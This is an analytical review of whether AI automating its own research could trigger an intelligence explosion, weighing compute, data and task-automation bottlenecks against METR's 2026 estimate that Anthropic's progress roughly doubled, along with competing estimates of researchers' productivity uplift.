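Ord's four stages assume that the loop becomes strong enough to accelerate. Some obstacles could prevent that by making each turn of the loop yield less than the next one requires. Others would only delay the acceleration or cap its pace, possibly at a very high level. Several could either prevent the acceleration or only delay or cap it, depending on how severe they turn out to be.

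### Compute for experiments

AI researchers usually have to train a model to test a new training method. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a public product. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

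Whether the extra researchers would still help depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as extra fertiliser can partly make up for a shortage of land. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. For example, a bus company with ten buses gains almost nothing from a hundredth driver. In AI research, labour could replace compute if better researchers designed cleverer experiments, ran smaller ones or skipped those unlikely to work, but not if every promising idea still needed a test that used a lot of compute.

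Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In the table's invented example, labour and compute matter equally at the start, and compute then stays fixed.

| Increase in research labour | Research output if elasticity is 0.5 | If elasticity is 1 | If elasticity is 2 |
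|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, however many researchers there are. With an elasticity of 0.8, output could reach 16 times its starting level, which leaves room for a large acceleration before the shortage of compute ends it.

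Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an elasticity below 1 rules out unending acceleration from software alone, unless ideas become easier to find as the field advances. They think this exception is implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could already produce an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, fixed compute stops mattering in the long run and the outcome depends on λ and β, as in the standard model.

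They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The two inputs are substitutes if companies respond by spending a larger share of their budget on compute, and complements if they spend a larger share on labour. When compute was measured in units of computation, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

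A second calculation counted experiments instead of computation, because algorithms that suit a small model may be bad for a large one, and researchers may therefore need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of computation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. By this measure, the same spending suggests that researchers and experiments are complements, meaning that firms struggle to replace experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

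One theoretical reason to prefer the version that counts experiments is that adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which it shouldn't have done if raw computation were the right measure. But this version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio of research compute to training compute from a single press report, which put it at a third for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data, although that is the input they want to study. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went on experiments, though an error in the ratio's level would do less harm than a change in the ratio over time. The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too, because it fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when they calculated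 compute prices differently.

One reply to the compute objection is that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of the frontier scale carried over reliably, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this raises output once but doesn't change the elasticity, so the ceiling moves up but doesn't disappear. It would keep rising only if AI systems kept improving at predicting large-scale results from small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could test how far labour replaces compute by giving research teams random amounts of each. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the chips.

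Compute could grow too, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues analyse this using a framework by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026), which combines feedback through algorithms with feedback through investment. If better AI raised output enough, and output paid for enough training compute, progress could accelerate through investment alone. But local opposition can slow this investment, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even so, a shortage of compute would probably delay an acceleration by years rather than prevent it.

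### Tasks that only people can do

Even with plenty of compute, AI may be unable to do some parts of research. Economists have studied a similar problem in the wider economy, called the Baumol effect. When some tasks progress rapidly, the slow ones take up a growing share of the total effort, until they limit how fast the whole economy can grow. This effect led Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive economic growth.

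But a remaining human share doesn't have to stop the acceleration if it shrinks fast enough. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model how much the speed of task automation matters for the whole economy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a similar model to AI research itself. He separates two kinds of progress that the standard model combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research output it produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

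An invented example shows why an acceleration needs AI systems that are both more efficient and able to do more of the research. Suppose research consists of 100 equally large tasks that must all advance together, and a laboratory has 100 human researchers. Without AI, one person works on each task. If AI systems can do half the tasks and supply as much labour as 100 people, the humans can all move to the other half. Every task then has two workers, and research goes twice as fast. If the AI systems become ten times as efficient but still can't do the other 50 tasks, those tasks still have two people each and the overall speed doesn't change. If instead the AI systems learn to do 90 of the tasks but supply no more labour, there are still only 200 workers for 100 tasks, so the speed still doesn't change. With both improvements, ten people work on each of the ten human tasks and the equivalent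 of about eleven on each of the others, so research goes ten times as fast as it did without AI.

The tasks in Tadepalli's model are less rigidly linked than these, but the slower of the two improvements, in efficiency or capability, still determines the pace in the long run. He expresses both as returns to research effort, and progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1. The efficiency return is r, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under his baseline assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises that ceiling about sixfold, compared with a doubling if the tasks were perfect complements.

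Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 the longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's test set that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. These figures give a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

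The efficiency return is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in published evidence, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are too uncertain and come from past rather than current AI development. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency was the lower return in 80% of the combinations. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

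The capability estimate is probably too favourable. It assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, yet some short tasks, such as judging which of two directions looks more promising, may be among the hardest to automate. The efficiency estimate divides the growth of efficiency, 0.92 a year in continuous terms, by the growth of research staff, 0.86, but leaves out the growth of compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's figure for the combined growth of OpenAI's labour and compute was about 1.15, and using it would lower the return to 0.8.

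Tadepalli acknowledges that his model omits compute for experiments. He also lists an omission that could make the model understate an acceleration. An AI system with better research judgement than any human counts only as a more efficient worker on the task of choosing directions, so the model leaves out an explosion that such judgement might drive. The model also does not cover full automation, since people always keep some share of the tasks. It is most useful for the period before full automation, when hard tasks could either prevent an acceleration or only limit it, depending on how quickly their share falls.

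### Algorithms that help only at larger scale

Many algorithmic improvements save little computation in a small model and a great deal in a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining older designs with and without individual innovations. Tadepalli reports that the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving only about a 2.6-fold gain that didn't depend on scale.

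If that pattern continued, better algorithms would achieve much less without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising algorithm quality further to 1,000 adds nothing until developers get more compute.

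They also offer a less worrying explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger systems. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods suited to the scale they had. We can't tell from Gundlach and colleagues' results how many such methods exist, because few people had much reason to search for them.

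If the bias towards large scale is inherent in AI, it could prevent a software intelligence explosion. Putting only the scale-independent growth, about 0.09 a year, into Tadepalli's calculation gives an efficiency return of roughly 0.1. This is a worst case, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the efficiency of training, while his model requires the efficiency of running AI. Even so, the result depends heavily on which past improvements would have worked with a fixed stock of chips. The bias would only delay a broader acceleration that included hardware, because new chips would remove the obstacle.

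### Training time and the limits of software

Long training runs slow each cycle of the loop, but they don't by themselves make its returns too small to sustain the acceleration. If every leading model took three months to train, a laboratory training them one after another would produce four a year. To reach a pace of 10x, or ten years' worth of progress in one year, without improving its models between runs, it would need two and a half years' worth of progress from each. That would be an extraordinary jump, but not impossible if millions of AI researchers had spent the three months preparing it.

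Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, as Eth and Davidson propose. They could also improve existing models rather than train new ones, which takes far less time but probably runs into diminishing returns sooner. Ord's theorem implies that a minimum training time would rule out growth to infinity, but the acceleration could still be very steep before training runs reached that minimum.

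Software efficiency must also have an upper limit, but nobody knows where it is. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 on one basic measure about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Some past gains can't be repeated. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

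How much a limit on software efficiency matters depends on how sharply progress would accelerate before reaching it. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software has to become about 360 times as efficient for its growth rate to rise tenfold, which is a smaller improvement than the one since 2019. A limit of 1,000 times present efficiency would therefore allow the full rise. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the same rise takes a 100,000-fold improvement, so the same limit would hold the growth rate to about four times its starting value. In both cases, progress would accelerate until the limit ended the acceleration and capped the pace. If the acceleration is gradual, that could happen well before progress became explosive.

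### Data and slow feedback

A shortage of data could slow the acceleration, because better algorithms may not make up for it. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously but distinguish between two ways of improving data. Better filtering of the text that models first learn from seems to give a one-time boost. Material for later training is easier to expand, and AI could help produce it, for instance by designing the practice environments in which models learn by trial and reward. They also cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, in which case data would be less likely to run short.

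Slow feedback from the outside world may be the harder problem. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs, but a company may need a year to learn whether a business plan worked. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the "narrow" abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that matter to the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and training other AI systems while improving much more slowly at managing people or running a hospital. For the broad abilities to accelerate too, better algorithms would have to keep raising them, and a lack of data from real workplaces could weaken that effect.

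Slow feedback would then delay the effects of an acceleration more than the acceleration itself. It could stop the loop only if further progress in AI research required some of the broad abilities, such as the judgement to recognise an important question. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might find many small improvements to algorithms but few of the major ones that would let it learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. They add that a narrow system might discover one of these major improvements while pursuing better benchmark scores, in which case narrow progress would quickly become broad.

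### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the loop's current strength, which can't be judged from any one of these obstacles alone. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that r is about 1, with algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripling each year. From past models, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

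They then compare this threshold with reported productivity gains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. By this measure, the loop was helping progress but wasn't strong enough to sustain an acceleration alone.

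But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the loop would have reached the threshold by the end of the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the same model to reach a more sceptical conclusion. He estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepts that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks and that it helps to improve itself. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and OpenAI's own data indicate that AI can still automate only short stretches of it. Smith (2026) summarises the argument in *Does it really matter if there's an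 intelligence explosion?*, saying that diminishing returns mean each increase in AI capability produces less of a speed-up.

His strongest argument is that even steady progress requires rapidly growing inputs. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of leading laboratories recently grew two- to threefold a year. This growth produced rapid progress but, for most of that time, little acceleration. If r is 1 and the growth of people and chips stops, AI has to triple total research effort every year just to maintain the previous pace. Much of the research effort that AI adds could therefore go into replacing growth in staff and chips that companies can no longer afford. Smith reports a related finding by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, based on spending data, that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last.

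In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubted that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. In the standard model, this amounts to a low λ, which would make r smaller and any acceleration more gradual. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert similarly expected no fast takeoff, although he did expect a year or more of rapid progress as AI made research easier.

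Naam's figure of five to ten is much less certain than the argument about inputs. Under Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions, a shortfall that large would mean AI had multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. Their own calculation used a factor of four and found a shortfall of less than two. So the disagreement is largely about how much of a researcher's reported productivity gain turns into research progress. The true figure is probably well below four, since staff may overestimate their gains and still have to wait for experiments. Naam also found no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September 2026, but METR's assessment of Anthropic two months later contradicts that claim. He expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies, and he grants that he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

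In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks the gap between short tasks and real research could close very quickly. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He points out that AI did this without showing much ability to ask deep questions or invent new theories, and argues that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a training recipe that works, so they could make a lot of progress by tirelessly trying and combining known ideas.

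Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) addresses several criticisms of this argument. Cindy Wu had objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal such as general intelligence into a measure that AI can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argued that better learning methods tend to work on far more than the problem that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to improve machine translation, but it also works well for generating text and images.

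Patel described a study he commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that used up to about $100,000 of computing. It compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training than better designs did. This supports Millidge's claim, but Patel argues that the data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, so AI that automates their work could improve data as well. His argument is convincing for that kind of data, but less so for skills that people learn through years of practice in a particular job and that nobody has written down.

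Patel also agrees with the sceptics that current systems are worse than people at almost every job. GPT-6, for example, can do remarkable mathematics but can't replace his video editor, he says. But he doesn't think AI needs to overcome this weakness before the acceleration begins. He argues that an AI unusually good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that its successors would then be more capable in general.

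This is a good answer to the objection that AI is still narrow, but a weaker one to the problem that experiments take a lot of time and computing power. Checking a mathematical proof takes very little work compared with finding it. A computer may write a new training recipe in seconds, but testing it at full scale can take thousands of chips and several weeks. AI research is therefore likely to progress as mathematics recently has only where small, quick tests reliably predict how a method will perform in a large model.

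## Has the acceleration begun?

By late 2026 progress had probably sped up at one leading AI company, Anthropic, and AI was probably a large part of the reason. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated a speedup of about 2x. It is harder to tell whether this was the start of an explosion, because a company can double its pace without a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating.

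### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests and redact anything not already public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

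The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR based its overall conclusion partly on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wrote that it wouldn't have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

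Someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the newer, unreleased internal models don't fit this pattern and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most employees gained access to each.

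A doubling was more than many outside researchers had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic came closer, saying in a public document in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version of that document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

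### How solid is the twofold figure?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from other choices, such as which models to include and how to spread the benchmark tasks along a scale of difficulty. The difficulty scale matters because capability has no natural unit. Going from solving 80% of a benchmark to solving 90% is a small step if the extra tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, and a large one if they are much harder. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

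Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.4 the better estimate, or that the company's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would favour a figure closer to 1.9.

The baseline could also be too low. Anthropic seems to have progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, and a return to its normal rate would look like acceleration. If its earlier progress was 20% below normal, for instance, a measured pace of 1.9x would be only about 1.5x the normal rate. Anthropic's models also now solve nearly everything in some of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

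Revenue gives an outside check, but not a very informative one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for. Growth in the total would speed up even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic grew any faster than before, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and so was becoming a larger part of the total.

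The redactions are a more serious problem, because they prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said this information could help other developers go faster. METR replied that readers now have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

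METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

The published scores alone are good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but weak evidence that it doubled. To accept the doubling, readers have to trust that METR weighed the unpublished evidence well. METR acknowledged that it has some incentive to avoid offending the companies that give it access, but that incentive is unlikely to lead it to exaggerate a finding that alarmed people.

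### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

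Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas now that AI writes the code. But every extra experiment also needs compute, and METR's statement about training compute doesn't cover compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this omission makes AI's share look too large.

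He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 multiplied by experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them three times as much compute. If it does, software progress triples, with labour contributing 55% of the increase (measured in logarithms) and compute 45%. If METR's 80% combines the two, AI labour accounts for only 44% of the acceleration and experiment compute for 36%.

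The argument assumes that Anthropic could get more compute without paying more for each unit. In practice, it would have to buy chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports his calculation that AI's share would reach 80% only if each doubling of compute made the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive. That would be a steep rise, but it may be possible when every AI company wants the same chips.

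Tadepalli and METR may be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic would have had little reason to run so many more experiments, so removing AI would also remove most of the benefit of the extra compute. On that reasoning, 80% could be right. Tadepalli's lower figure is closer to what AI would have achieved if Anthropic had kept experiment compute on its old path. That figure matters more for a software intelligence explosion, in which compute doesn't grow. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates compute and how much of its research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Publishing such figures regularly would make the dispute easier to settle.

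### Why a doubled pace needs much faster researchers

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a three-step calculation to estimate a labour uplift of perhaps 10x. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

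Cotra begins with "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms had to supply all of the extra progress. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four would require three units from algorithms, triple their old rate. If algorithms had instead contributed two units a year to compute's one, doubling the total from three to six would require five units from algorithms, 2.5 times their old rate. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

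Next, she accounts for the experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling progress then takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives a labour uplift of between 4x and 9x.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. At the old pace, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset this. At the new pace, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the pace at 2x. For example, if algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast, the required labour uplift starts at about 6x. If several months of rapid progress then make each improvement take 25% more work, the required uplift rises to almost 10x. Cotra settles on roughly 10x, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

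A 10x uplift speeds up research more than having ten times as many staff would, because the larger staff would duplicate some of one another's work. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

The calculation magnifies any error in the estimated pace. METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Under Cotra's first two steps, 1.3x gives a labour uplift of only 2x to 2.6x, while 3x gives 16x to 25x. Extra experiment compute would lower all of these figures. In Tadepalli's case, where labour and experiment compute rise together, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes only 2.5 times as much of each. An uplift of 10x is therefore plausible only if the pace has doubled and Anthropic didn't greatly increase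 the compute its researchers use for experiments.

### What researchers report, and what their code implies

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October 2026. Cotra thinks this matches her estimate surprisingly well. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence.

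There is good reason to be cautious about such reports. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster (METR, 2026). METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but it has since had trouble measuring the gain, partly because lower pay affected which developers took part and partly because it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

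Larger surveys have found smaller gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers' median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. Speed tends to overstate value because people can be much faster at tasks that don't matter much. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this plausible but says the true figure is probably somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything.

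Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the uplift from the amount of code produced rather than from self-reports. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used the formula U = M^β, where U is the labour uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. This assumes that AI helped only with code.

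The estimated uplift barely changes if code and other research work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, researchers gain little from extra code alone, so they move their time to other work. Eight times as much code then implies that AI has made coding about 23 times as fast and that researchers spend only 17% of their time on it, which gives an uplift of 2.75x. With an elasticity of 2, coding is only 4.8 times as fast but takes up 83% of their time, and the uplift is 2.91x. Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up routine code more than important code.

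The code may be worth less than before. AI tends to write more lines to do the same job. METR's 2025 experiment gave a rough central estimate of 1.83 times as many, and correcting for this lowers the uplift to about 2x. Researchers also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an attractive diagram of a project's structure, and some may spend more time coding because it has become more fun. But even a 1.3-fold gain in the rest of their work would raise the original 2.8x to 3.2x. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5x, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

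| Estimate | Period | Speed-up of researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers (value of work) | Early 2026 | 1.4–2x |
| Anthropic's survey of research staff | March 2026 | 4x |
| Kwa, from code output | April–June 2026 | About 2.5x |
| Cotra, from the doubled pace | October 2026 | About 10x |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | 12x |

Part of the gap between Kwa and Cotra comes from timing. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter, so the uplift had probably grown further by October. Kwa's estimate also covers only help with coding. Even allowing for both differences, the gap is large. With Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 2.5x makes software progress about 1.65 times as fast. If training compute grows as before, overall capability improves only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which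 is near the bottom of METR's range. Either AI became much more useful to researchers over the summer in ways that line counts don't capture, or something besides AI labour contributed a good deal to the doubling, or both.

### Doing the work and choosing the work

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding problems rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

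AI has also become very good at running experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In a larger test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weak supervisor. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

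Choosing what to work on has been harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. The increase is evidence that AI's research judgement is improving, but the test doesn't show that Claude generally chooses better than people, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

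METR's wider tests, published on 20 November, showed a similar division. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon measurements, which had reached their limit and could show only that Mythos Preview handled tasks of at least 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

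Slow feedback probably explains much of this gap. It can take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so good choices are hard to reward in training. The gap also fits what METR saw at Anthropic, where AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

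Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it lacks good judgement, since most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people spend nearly all their time choosing directions while AI does the rest, each person can direct far more work. This convincingly explains how the pace could double, but less convincingly why the acceleration would continue indefinitely, because once AI does nearly everything else, further gains depend on how quickly people can make good choices.

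### Earlier automation, or an explosion as well?

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's findings. The first is that full automation of AI research will come sooner, and the second is that progress will keep accelerating once it arrives. He thinks the evidence strongly supports the first, since AI is already speeding up research more than he expected and is also improving faster. He thinks it supports the second only moderately. To explain why, he breaks the loop into three links and examines the evidence on each.

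The first link is from more capable AI to more research labour. AI's contribution to labour grew very quickly while index scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress. Davidson would have expected such a large increase to require much more progress, so he now considers this link much stronger than he used to. How much stronger depends on the labour uplift, which could be anywhere from about 2x to more than 10x.

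The second link is from more labour to more total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments. Davidson thinks the doubling is evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. For instance, if labour and compute matter equally and their elasticity of substitution is 0.5, extra labour can at most double research output, but Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress had to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

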